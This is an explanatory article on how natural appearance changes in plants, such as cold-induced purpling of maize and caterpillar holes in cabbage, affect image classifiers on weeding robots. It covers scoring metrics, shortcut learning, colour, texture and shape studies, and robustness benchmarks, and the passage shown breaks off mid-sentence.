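# How natural changes in appearance affect image classifiers in farm machines and other safety-relevant uses

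## What counts as a natural appearance change?

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image, or a region of one, to a class such as crop or weed. Farm machines use classifiers to choose which plants to spray, cut or leave, and driverless vehicles use them to tell a person from a post. Engineers build a classifier by fitting it to labelled photographs, and it works best on new images that resemble them. Outdoors, that resemblance varies with the season, the weather and the health of the plants. A *natural appearance change* is a change in how an object looks that no attacker caused and that doesn't alter the object's correct class. *Robustness* is how well a model maintains its performance under a stated range of changes.

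Suppose a weeding robot in a field of young maize is set to spare maize and destroy everything else. Its developers trained the classifier on green seedlings, but after a week of sunny days and cold nights, the seedlings in the field are purple. If the classifier now labels them as weeds, the robot kills healthy plants that would soon have turned green again. Later in the summer, the same robot weeds cabbages whose leaves are full of holes eaten by caterpillars. A farm worker would still recognize both crops easily.

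*Seattle's AI weed wars* (Cook, 2026) describes two Seattle-area firms with machines of this kind already in use. TerraClear maps individual weeds across whole fields, and Carbon Robotics kills weeds with lasers. According to SlashGear's *New AI Model Lets Farm Robots Identify Weeds*, Carbon Robotics used to need about 24 hours of new labelling and retraining whenever soil or weather made a familiar weed look slightly different. Its chief executive, Paul Mikesell, says a new model, which the company trained on more than 150 million labelled plants, has removed that need. The article gives no test results to support his claim.

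### Purple leaves and chewed ones

The purple comes from anthocyanins, a family of red to purple plant pigments. *Prevalent Purple Plants Perennially Puzzle Producers* (Nielsen, 2022) links the colour to bright days followed by nights of roughly 4 to 15 °C, when maize has three to six developed leaves. The leaves make sugar during the day, but the plant uses it slowly on a cold night, so it builds up. Because the pigment molecules contain sugar, the surplus promotes pigment production. Nielsen, an agronomist at Purdue University, adds that nobody clearly understands the trigger. Genes also matter, since sometimes only one of two maize hybrids in the same field turns purple. The colour usually fades as the weather warms, and it does not reduce yield if sun and cold were the only cause.

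Laboratory work supports the link with cold. Christie, Alfenito and Walbot (1994), in *Impact of low-temperature stress on general phenylpropanoid and anthocyanin pathways*, moved week-old maize seedlings to 10 °C. Within 24 hours, transcripts of the gene for chalcone synthase, an enzyme the plant needs to make anthocyanin, had risen at least 50-fold. The colder and longer the treatment, the more pigment the seedlings accumulated in every tested line that could make anthocyanin.

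Cold can also change seedlings in ways other than turning them purple. In *Understanding and Comprehensive Evaluation of Cold Resistance in the Seedlings of Multiple Maize Genotypes*, seedlings of 39 genotypes kept at 10 °C for seven days were 48.6% shorter than seedlings kept at 22 °C and had 20.3% less chlorophyll, the green pigment. Cool, wet weather can turn maize yellow instead, according to Ohio State University Extension's *Early Corn Coloration*, and the green should return after a few sunny days above about 21 °C. Cold affects the colour of other crops too. In *Transcriptome analysis reveals anthocyanin regulation in Chinese cabbage*, the leaves of plants under lasting cold began to turn purple after 25 days. A developer who wants a classifier to cover cold-stressed crops therefore has to consider colour, size and crop variety together, and allow for changes that may disappear within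 days.

Chewing insects alter shape and texture more than colour. Diamondback moth larvae eat small holes, which the State of Maine's page *Cabbage Worms* describes as "shothole" damage, while the imported cabbageworm can strip a mature plant to stems and veins. Some caterpillars graze only the surface and leave a thin, window-like layer of leaf. In an image taken from above the row, a hole replaces leaf with soil and adds a ragged edge.

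### Training and scoring a classifier

Training starts with people, who photograph plants and label each picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks: long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn the pixel values of an image into one raw score *z* for each class. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the raw scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

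p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

The classifier outputs the class with the highest value. During training, a program compares this output with the human label, computes a penalty (commonly −log of the value for the correct class) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this many times across all the training images. Engineers then test the finished model on images kept out of training. If those images come from the same fields and weeks as the training images, the result shows how well the model works in those fields and weeks. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A cold snap can cause one.

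A classifier in the narrow sense gives one label to a picture or a patch of it. A *detector* also locates objects, usually by drawing a box around each plant and attaching a class and a confidence value. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Deep learning–based approaches for weed detection in crops*, also reviewed segmentation models, which trace a plant's outline by giving a class to every pixel. A label of "weed present" for the whole picture is enough to switch on a spray nozzle, but a laser needs the weed's position to aim.

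Suppose that the robot from the opening case examines 1,000 plants on the morning after the cold. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Classifier's label: maize | Classifier's label: weed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Really maize** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Really weed** | 20 | 880 | 900 |

The classifier is right 940 times out of 1,000, an accuracy of 94%, but the top row shows that it recognises only 60 of the 100 maize plants. *Recall* is the share of real objects of a class that the model recognises, so recall for maize is 0.60. The *miss rate* is one minus recall, or 0.40, which in this field means 40 dead maize plants. *Precision* is the share of the model's labels for a class that are correct. Of the 80 plants labelled maize, 60 were maize, so precision for maize is 0.75.

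The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. It is 0.67 for maize and 0.97 for weeds. *Macro F1* is the average of the classes' F1 scores, here 0.82. It gives each class equal weight, so the 100 maize plants count as much as the 900 weeds, and the poor performance on maize that accuracy hid clearly lowers the score.

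Detectors need a score that also covers position. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps enough with the box a person drew. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Lowering the confidence at which the detector reports a plant generally raises recall and lowers precision. *Average precision* summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and *mAP* (mean average precision) is its mean over all classes, from 0 to 1. mAP depends heavily on the required overlap, so a figure reported without that threshold is hard to interpret. One detector in Zhao and Wang's review, working on aerial images of maize and soybean fields, had an average precision for broadleaved weeds of 86% at a required overlap of 0.25 and 45% at 0.5.

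### Object, scene and camera

Appearance changes can usefully be sorted by where they arise, because that largely determines who can do something about them. In *Challenges in automatic and selective plant-clearing*, Mayran de Chamisso, Cotten and colleagues (2024) encountered all the main sources on a single machine, a tractor-mounted cutter they were developing that must clear vegetation around young planted conifers without cutting the conifers.

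Some changes were in the *object* itself. Dust and moisture altered the colour of the saplings, and on some plots a deer repellent had turned them white. People applied the repellent, but it counts as natural here because nobody applied it to fool a machine. The team had begun with multispectral cameras, which record more bands of light than ordinary cameras do. A simple comparison of spectra separated the plants well in the laboratory. In the field, however, saplings differed from one another about as much as they differed from other species, and the team went back to ordinary colour images. Differences in pigment, insect damage and age also count as changes in the object.

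The *scene* consists of the light, weather, season, soil, and other plants that block the view. Ferns often towered over the saplings and hid them, and the light could switch quickly between bright and dark.

The *camera* can also change how plants look in an image. Tall saplings went partly out of focus, and lenses get dirty outdoors. Before the engineers fixed the white balance, the setting that determines which colour the camera treats as neutral, the camera made the plants and soil look purple.

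Like the cold maize, that last fault gives the classifier purple leaves where the training images had green ones. A fixed white balance corrects the camera fault but not the maize, because a cold seedling really is purple. The soil's colour distinguishes the two cases, because only the camera fault changes it. In practice, sources of change also occur together. A single rain shower wets the leaves, darkens the soil and leaves drops on the lens.

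Roboticists already know about these changes. *Agricultural Robotics* (2018), a white paper from the British research network UK-RAS, stated that vision systems on farms must cope with changes in lighting, weather, background and the appearance of the object itself. It listed adapting to seasons, new pests and new crop varieties as an open challenge, and noted that most work covered only training before a robot goes into service.

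### When is a mistake a fair one to count?

A classifier's error after a change in appearance is evidence of poor robustness only if two conditions hold. The change must leave the correct class the same, and a competent person must still be able to recognise that class from the image.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed a requirement based on human perception that engineers can check. If a change in an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's. To measure how much change people tolerate, they showed about 2,000 participants pictures of cars altered in eight ways, including blur, artificial frost and shifts in brightness. They rated visible degradation on a scale where 0 means no harmful change. For frost, they concluded that a model's accuracy should not drop while degradation is at or below 0.84.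 Under a second requirement, the model only has to keep giving the label it gave before the alteration, right or wrong, so nobody needs to label the test images.

These thresholds do not apply to a maize field. Nearly everyone can recognise a car, but telling a maize seedling from a grass weed takes practice, which is why the test above relies on a *competent* person, meaning someone who could do the weeding by hand. The alterations were also computer edits of whole pictures, whereas a caterpillar eats parts of leaves. The principle still holds despite both differences, but how to turn it into robustness scores is a separate matter.

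The same principle separates natural changes from *adversarial images*, which somebody has crafted to make a model fail. An attacker typically computes which small pixel changes push the classifier's scores furthest towards a wrong class, and the result can look identical to the original. A cold night changes plants visibly and without any such search, often by a large amount and in the same direction across a whole field. Hu and colleagues point out that much of the existing work on robustness tests models only on images very close to the original, with changes that people can barely see. A model that passes such a test may still fail on frosted plants or purple maize.

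The two conditions are easy to apply to a cabbage with a dozen holes. Other plants give more trouble.

**A cabbage plant eaten to the stem** is still a cabbage, and it may be worth keeping. *Imported Cabbageworm in Home Gardens* (Day and Kuhar, 2017) notes that cabbage can sometimes recover once the caterpillars are gone. If an image is tightly cropped around the stump, a person quite possibly could not tell that it is a cabbage. In a wider image, the stump stands in line with its neighbours at the planting distance, and a hand weeder would leave it alone. A fair comparison therefore has to give the person and the model the same image. If both fail on the tightly cropped one, the result does not show that the classifier lacks robustness, although the machine's designers might question why they gave it such a narrow view.

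Whether a change in appearance should change the classifier's answer also depends on its list of classes. Zhao and Wang describe a segmentation system, DeepVeg, with separate classes for crops and for damaged rapeseed leaves. Insect damage changes a rapeseed leaf's correct class in this system, so users want the answer to change.

**Leaf colour as diagnostic evidence.** A weeding robot should recognise purple maize as maize, so the photograph is a fair test for it. For a classifier that diagnoses crop disorders, the colour is part of the evidence, and a model that ignored it would be a poor diagnostic tool. Kansas State University's *Purple color in corn seedlings* reports that agronomists and growers who find purple seedlings often think first of phosphorus deficiency, which also tends to come with stunted plants and thin stalks. If the real cause was a cold night, a wrong diagnosis can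 fairly be counted against the classifier only if an expert could have avoided it from the same photograph. Often the expert would want to see the field, because a close-up of one leaf doesn't show how the purpling is distributed. Nielsen explains that purpling from cold and genetics tends to be uniform, while patches that follow soil type or drainage suggest some further stress on the roots.

**An unknown species.** A weed species that is new to a region is a distribution shift but not a natural appearance change, because the plant's appearance has not changed. Zhao and Wang note that detectors can find only the weed species in their training data. If the classes are named species, the new weed has no correct class, but the softmax values still add up to 1 over the listed species, so one of them gets the highest score. If the only classes are crop and weed, a correct answer exists, and it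 is reasonable to expect the model to give it. The visibility condition still applies. Mayran de Chamisso and colleagues found that some grass was almost indistinguishable from a conifer sapling when viewed from directly above, and they suggested tilting the camera.

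## Why can a colour change or a few holes alter a classifier's answer?

Some programs that separate plants from soil contain no neural network, only a formula that a person chose. A common one is the excess green index, or ExG, which uses the red, green and blue values of a single pixel:

ExG = (2G − R − B) / (R + G + B)

The program labels a pixel as plant if its ExG is above a threshold and as soil otherwise. According to *A Public Image Database for Benchmark of Plant Seedling Classification Algorithms* (2017), Woebbecke and colleagues compared several colour formulas in 1995. They found that 2g − r − b, which is ExG written in colour shares, and a modified measure of hue were best at separating green plants from soil and crop residue. *Dicotyledon Weed Quantification Algorithm for Selective Herbicide Application in Maize Crops* describes a later method for selective spraying that uses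 ExG with a fixed threshold to identify vegetation pixels. *Towards reducing chemical usage for weed control in agriculture* uses a threshold of 0.08 on aerial images of young maize, chosen by trying values until the result covered as much of the green vegetation as possible. It notes that the best value may change with the lighting, the image quality and the plants.

Three invented pixels show what happens when a leaf turns purple.

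| Pixel | R | G | B | ExG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green leaf | 60 | 120 | 40 | 0.64 |
| Soil | 120 | 90 | 70 | −0.04 |
| Purpled leaf | 110 | 70 | 90 | −0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.08, the program labels the purpled leaf as soil. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the purpled leaf scores below the soil, so any threshold low enough to accept the leaf would also accept the soil.

If g is green's share of the pixel's total, G / (R + G + B), then red and blue together make up 1 − g, and the formula reduces to ExG = 3g − 1. The index therefore depends only on green's share, which is 55% for the green leaf, 32% for the soil and 26% for the purpled leaf. A shadow that halves all three colour values leaves that share unchanged, which is useful outdoors. Anthocyanin lowers the share by absorbing green light. If the leaf's colour moves in a straight line from the green values to the purple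 ones, it reaches the threshold 60% of the way along, at (90, 90, 70), a dull olive.

Holes in a leaf don't cause errors in ExG, because the rule correctly labels the soil that shows through them. They can cause errors only if another program later uses the outline of the green patch to tell maize from a weed.

Field tests show that ExG's success also depends on what surrounds the plant. *Estimation of sorghum seedling number from drone image* sampled 36 images of sorghum fields and found a clear gap between plant and soil pixels. *Multi-feature machine learning model for automatic segmentation of green fractional vegetation cover* reports poor results outdoors once the crop's leaves covered most of the soil. That experiment set its threshold automatically, using a method that works best when plant and soil pixels form two distinct groups. ExG also did badly on frosted leaves in *Multi-component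 gradient enhancement for accurate frost detection and quantification on leaf surfaces*, but the researchers blamed the soil and weeds in the background, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of leaf colour.

### From a fixed rule to a learned score

In a learned classifier, training sets the weights. A toy version with two features is enough to show how a change in appearance moves the answer. Suppose that *greenness* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a plant's colour matches healthy maize, and *shape* measures how closely its outline does. The weeds in the training fields were a duller green, so both features help. Training has produced this score:

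s = 4 · greenness + 2 · shape − 3

The logistic function, p(crop) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), turns the score s into a value between 0 and 1. It is the same as the softmax for two classes when s is the difference between their raw scores. A healthy seedling with greenness 0.9 and shape 0.8 has s = 3.6 + 1.6 − 3 = 2.2, so p(crop) is about 0.90. The robot spares any plant with p(crop) above 0.5.

After a cold night, greenness drops to 0.3 and the score to −0.2. The output is 0.45, so the robot destroys the seedling. If caterpillars had halved the shape value to 0.4 and left the colour alone, the score would be 1.4 and the output 0.80, so the seedling would survive. With both kinds of damage, the output is 0.27.

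Each change in appearance reduces the healthy plant's margin of 2.2 by the size of the change multiplied by its weight, and these reductions add up. Purpling reduces the margin by 2.4, enough to change the classifier's answer, while the holes reduce it by only 0.8. An intact seedling is classified as a "weed" once its greenness has fallen by 0.55, but a chewed one needs a fall of only 0.35 because the holes have already reduced its margin.

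Now suppose that a different training run had produced s = greenness + 6 · shape − 3.5.

| Seedling | Greenness | Shape | p(crop), colour-heavy model | p(crop), shape-heavy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Purple | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Chewed | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Purple and chewed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The two models give the same answer for the healthy seedling but have opposite weaknesses. If every test photograph shows plants like that seedling, the engineers can't tell which model they have.

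The toy classifier leaves out most of what makes a deep network hard to analyse. A deep network starts from pixels rather than a ready-made greenness value, and its layers compute their own features, usually small edges and patches of colour first and combinations of them later. ResNet-50, a standard network that appears in several of the experiments below, has about 25.6 million adjustable weights. Its features also interact: a colour may count only where a certain edge is present, so the same purpling can change the score a lot in one photograph and hardly at all in another. A hole lowers the shape value in the toy classifier, but in a deep network its edges and the soil visible through it may also count in favour of another class. Since no single weight in such a network stands for greenness, researchers usually have to alter images and record how the answers change.

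### Shortcuts in the training images

Any feature that predicts the class in the training images helps to reduce the training penalty, whether it is the outline of a leaf or the colour of the table beneath it. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the class in the training images but not reliably in use. For example, greenness is a shortcut for recognising maize if every training photograph was taken in a warm week.

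A strong shortcut can also keep better features from gaining weight. In the logistic model, each training image adjusts the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the output for the correct class. As the shortcut pushes p from around 0.5 to 0.99, this factor shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, so the image adds only a fiftieth as much to the weight on shape. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured this effect in a network that flags toxic comments. The training signal quickly vanished for the majority of examples, but for the minority, where the shortcut failed, it started high and faded later. Earlier work that they cite found that networks at this stage tend to overfit the minority, fitting those particular examples instead of finding a feature that works for all of them.

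The best-documented agricultural case is PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,305 photographs of single leaves in 38 classes. Each class is either a crop with a particular disease or a healthy crop. Photographers laid picked leaves on a grey or black background outdoors and used one digital camera. Many researchers have reported accuracies above 98% on this dataset. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, kept only eight background pixels from each image, four from the corners and four from the midpoints of the sides. Noyan trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on these pixels from 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. It classified 49.0% of the test images correctly.

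Random guessing among 38 equally common classes would be right 2.6% of the time. PlantVillage's classes differ in size, so always naming the largest would do somewhat better, but still far below 49%. As a control, Noyan applied the same eight-pixel procedure to pictures of handwritten digits, whose backgrounds carry no information about the digit. The forest scored 11.7%, against 10% for guessing.

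The plain backgrounds have no natural connection with disease, so he attributes the result to *capture bias*, meaning traces of the camera, the lighting and the photographer's habits. If, for example, someone photographed most of the leaves with one disease on a single cloudy afternoon, the shade of grey behind the leaves would identify the disease. Removing the background may not solve the problem, because the same light fell on the leaf. A random forest given only a measure of each image's blur scored 11.7% on whole images and 10.0% on leaves alone. These results are weaker evidence, because uneven class sizes can account for part of such low scores.

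Noyan's experiment shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that any particular deep network uses it. He points to an earlier network by Mohanty and colleagues, trained on PlantVillage, whose accuracy fell from 99% to 31% on images from other online sources. A shortcut would explain this drop, but so would ordinary differences between the sets of images.

Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, tested a deep network on 20,638 PlantVillage images in 15 classes. They tried to stop it from relying on backgrounds by training it further on equal parts original photographs, leaves on black, and leaves on random blurred backgrounds. It then scored 98.97% on original images, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. The paper compares the last figure with 6.7% for random guessing, but always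 naming the largest class would be right 15.5% of the time, and the network's score is only modestly above that. Some of that margin probably comes from the leaf's outline, which stays visible as a gap in the background. The paper gives two different accuracies for the network before this extra training, 99.13% and 99.58%, so small differences between its figures are weak evidence.

The method for cutting out the leaves has the same weakness as ExG. It selects pixels within fixed ranges of hue, saturation and brightness, and Molhi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be sensitive to leaves that are not green or are badly discoloured. On a diseased leaf, brown tissue could end up in the "background" image and help the network identify the disease.

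### What happens when only the colours change?

Two older experiments changed the colours of photographs but left the objects in place. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) described each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (vividness) and value (brightness). They shifted the hue and saturation of every pixel in an image by the same amounts and kept the value fixed. The green and purpled leaf pixels from the ExG example have hues of 105° and 330°, which are 135° apart on the wheel, but similar values of 120 and 110.

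One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and a network called VGG16 that classified 93.6% of the unaltered test images correctly. For each image, a program tried up to 1,000 random colour shifts and stopped as soon as the network's answer changed. This search reduced accuracy to 5.7%. For a network that other researchers had trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%.

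The 5.7% figure is a worst case, because a program searched for it. A single random shift of hue changed the answer for just over 14% of the images, and this result is more relevant to natural change. Even so, the shift differs from purpling because it recolours the background as well as the object.

Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, studied wrong white balance, a colour change that cameras produce. They started from 1,797 correctly balanced reference photographs and ten versions of each, one for every combination of five colour settings and two processing styles. They compared each photograph with its versions to calculate how a wrong setting transforms colours. To alter a new photograph, their program found the 25 reference photographs with the most similar colours and blended the corresponding transformations. They applied it to the validation images of ImageNet,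 a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and produced 491,010 altered pictures. Six well-known networks, including ResNet-50, lost 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points of accuracy. Two segmentation networks lost only 2.4 and 2.6 points.

A calculated colour cast may not match a real one, so Afifi and Brown also rendered 518 raw camera files, which hold the sensor's readings before white balance, with different settings to produce 15,098 test images. Accuracy fell by about six points for both a small network (from 46.7% to 40.4%) and a larger one, AlexNet (from 79.2% to 73.4%). These are averages over several settings, some of which were probably close to correct for the scene, so a strong colour cast may lower accuracy by more than six points. Both research teams reduced the losses by adding recoloured copies to the training images. The networks date from about 2012 to 2016,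 so these figures are historical.

### Texture or shape?

Whether a chewed leaf confuses a classifier depends partly on whether the classifier relies on the leaf's surface or its outline. A cabbage leaf with a dozen holes still has plenty of normal surface, but its outline has changed. Researchers have argued about which one convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely on more. CNNs are image networks that apply the same small filters across the whole picture.

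Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and four CNNs on 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed. A program made the images, drawn from 16 everyday categories, by giving the shape of one object the texture of another, for example a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 22.1%. The other three networks chose the shape between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

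The researchers suspected that the preference for texture came from the training images. Other work had shown that a modified ResNet-50 restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels could place the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the full network. Small patches therefore predict many labels without the object's overall shape, so texture may serve as a shortcut. To test this, the researchers repainted every ImageNet training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. The network's design was unchanged, so the original preference for texture must have come largely from the data.

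Geirhos and colleagues also found that people and networks recognised objects as well in greyscale as in colour. This is consistent with the colour experiments, because a network can cope with missing colour and still fail when a hue shift or a wrong white balance makes the colour misleading.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the repainted images. The "texture" that the program transferred often included colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so the texture class filled more of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

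Instead, they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of 800 images. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each achieved on the intact images.

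| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

With basic training, ResNet-50 performed fairly well without texture but lost most of its performance when local shape was removed. A modern training recipe more than doubled the share of performance the same network kept without local shape, but some other designs with up-to-date training, such as EfficientNet, still kept only about a quarter.

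Of these alterations, shuffling small pieces is the most like insect damage, but it is much harsher. A caterpillar removes parts of a leaf and leaves the rest in place, while shuffling moves almost everything and adds straight edges that plants don't have. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the networks, and that no filter completely removes any one cue. The 27.6% figure therefore can't be used to predict how a classifier would perform on chewed cabbages, but it makes it plausible that damage to leaf edges can matter even when most of the surface is intact.

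Their other experiments suggest that ImageNet results may not apply directly to farms. They trained ResNet-50 on several kinds of pictures and found that networks for everyday photographs relied most on local shape, while those for medical images relied most on colour. Networks for aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to loss of texture, and they also lost noticeable accuracy without colour. Pictures from a drone that maps weeds from high above a field may resemble aerial images more than everyday photographs.

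Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further faults in the repainted images. People often disagreed about which texture an image showed. The usual score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The researchers built a replacement set of 6,000 images that present shape and texture separately. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on the new set, compared with 0.77 on the repainted images. They also argue that Burgert and colleagues did not fully account for fine-grained texture.

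The drop from 0.77 to 0.49 is partly due to a difference in what the two image sets test. The repainted images test which cue a network follows when the two conflict, while the newer set tests how well it can use each cue alone, in classes that the researchers chose because one cue identifies them clearly. Purple maize resembles a conflict, since its outline fits maize but its colour does not. After these two studies, the claim that CNNs are texture-biased by nature looks doubtful. Neither study contradicts the view that training changes what a network relies on, so an engineer has to test the particular classifier on the particular crop.

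### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier estimates p(class | image), the probability of each class given the picture, and training can stop improving it once a few features are enough to tell the classes apart. A *generative classifier* instead estimates p(image | class), how probable the picture would be if the plant were maize, a weed, or another class. It then uses Bayes' rule to choose the class with the largest p(image | class) × p(class), where p(class) is how common the class is. To do well in training, the model has to account for the whole image, including the leaf's outline, even if the background alone would identify the class.

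Li and colleagues built such classifiers from diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. The program adds random noise to a photograph, and the model estimates that noise once for each possible class, assuming each time that the picture shows that class. The program repeats this with different noise and picks the class with the smallest average error. For text, they used a small language model in a similar way.

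They trained every model from scratch and compared this method with standard training and three published remedies for shortcuts on five benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the background usually reveals whether a bird is a land or water species. In CelebA, the task is to identify whether a person is blond, and the dataset contains few blond men. The Camelyon test images show tissue from a hospital that supplied no training data. FMoW uses satellite images, and CivilComments uses online comments. The table shows percentage accuracy on the new hospital's images for Camelyon and on the worst-performing group for the others.

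| Benchmark | Standard training | Best of the three remedies | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier came first on all five benchmarks, but its lead over the best remedy ranged from half a point to more than 46 points. On CivilComments, its ordinary accuracy was also much lower, at 79.8% compared with 90.6% for standard training. The generative image model had 395 million weights, while the smallest network it competed with had 26 million. Li and colleagues tested whether size explained the gains by enlarging the ordinary networks, which did not help on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the generative model came first even though it was the smaller one.

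They also studied simulated data with one reliable feature and one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time. A simple generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression, the learned version of the toy score above, needed thousands. When they made the reliable feature noisier, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. That could matter for crops, because leaf shape varies with age, variety and viewing angle.

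None of the five benchmarks contains farm images. The training data in Waterbirds and CelebA also include a few examples that break the shortcut, whereas a classifier trained only in warm weeks has seen no purple maize. A generative model might still classify purple maize correctly. If its training images of both maize and weeds were all green, purple leaves would be improbable under either class, and the model could then tell the plants apart by their outline. Nobody has shown that this happens in a field, and the method is slow. With ten classes and 100 rounds of noise, it would run its network 1,000 times for each plant, while an ordinary classifier runs once. Li and colleagues describe the computation required as impractically high.

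## How is robustness to natural changes measured?

To test whether a classifier can recognise purple maize, an engineer needs correctly labelled pictures of purple maize and a way to score the classifier's answers. The engineer can edit existing photographs, collect new ones, or use an image generator. Each method controls some variables but not others. The choice of measure also matters, because two common measures can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

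### Computed corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by a program that damages ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects, such as pixelation. Each damaged image can be compared with its undamaged original, so if a classifier's answer changes, the corruption is almost certainly the cause. The comparison isn't perfect, because the program saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which adds a little compression damage to each.

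Fog usually hides more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error for corruption c is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + A(2,c) + … + A(5,c)]

where E(s,c) is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong at severity s, and A(s,c) is AlexNet's share. The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

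Here is an invented example for one corruption, with error rates in per cent.

| | Undamaged | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| Newer network | 24 | 34 | 44 | 54 | 64 | 74 | 270 |

The newer network's corruption error is 270/350, or 77%, but its error rate on undamaged images was already 20 points lower than AlexNet's. To measure only the damage that the corruption adds, Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on undamaged images before dividing. The newer network's added errors sum to 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150, and AlexNet's to 130, so the newer network's relative corruption error is 150/130, or 115%. It makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet does, but fog raises its error rate more.

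ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on undamaged images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless found negligible changes in relative robustness between AlexNet and the ResNets. ResNet-50's corruption error also varied widely with the type of corruption. It was 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur.

ImageNet-C covers changes in the camera fairly well, changes in the scene partly, and changes in the object not at all. Its "frost" corruption imitates ice crystals on a lens or window, so the plant in the picture stays green. A low mCE is therefore not direct evidence that a classifier can handle purple or chewed maize. An engineer could write a sixteenth corruption that turns leaves purple, but the program would have to find the leaves to color them without recoloring the soil. The altered images would also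 lack the stunting that cold causes in real seedlings.

A robot driving along a row photographs each seedling several times, and its classifier's answer should not keep changing. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure this. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture gradually tilts, brightens or slides sideways. Its basic measure, the *flip probability*, is the share of steps at which the classifier's answer changes. Three changes in 30 steps give a flip probability of 10%. A classifier that calls a maize seedling a weed in every frame has a flip probability of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

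### New photographs

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, now called ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that produced the original as closely as they could. The pictures came from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and paid workers checked them under the original instructions. Classifiers still lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set. The classifier with the highest original accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

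With 10,000 images, chance moves a score by only about one point. Another possible cause was that researchers had spent years tuning networks against the old test images, so the old scores might have been inflated. If so, the latest networks, which had had the most tuning, should have gained little on the new images. They actually gained slightly more there than on the old ones, as the fitted line shows:

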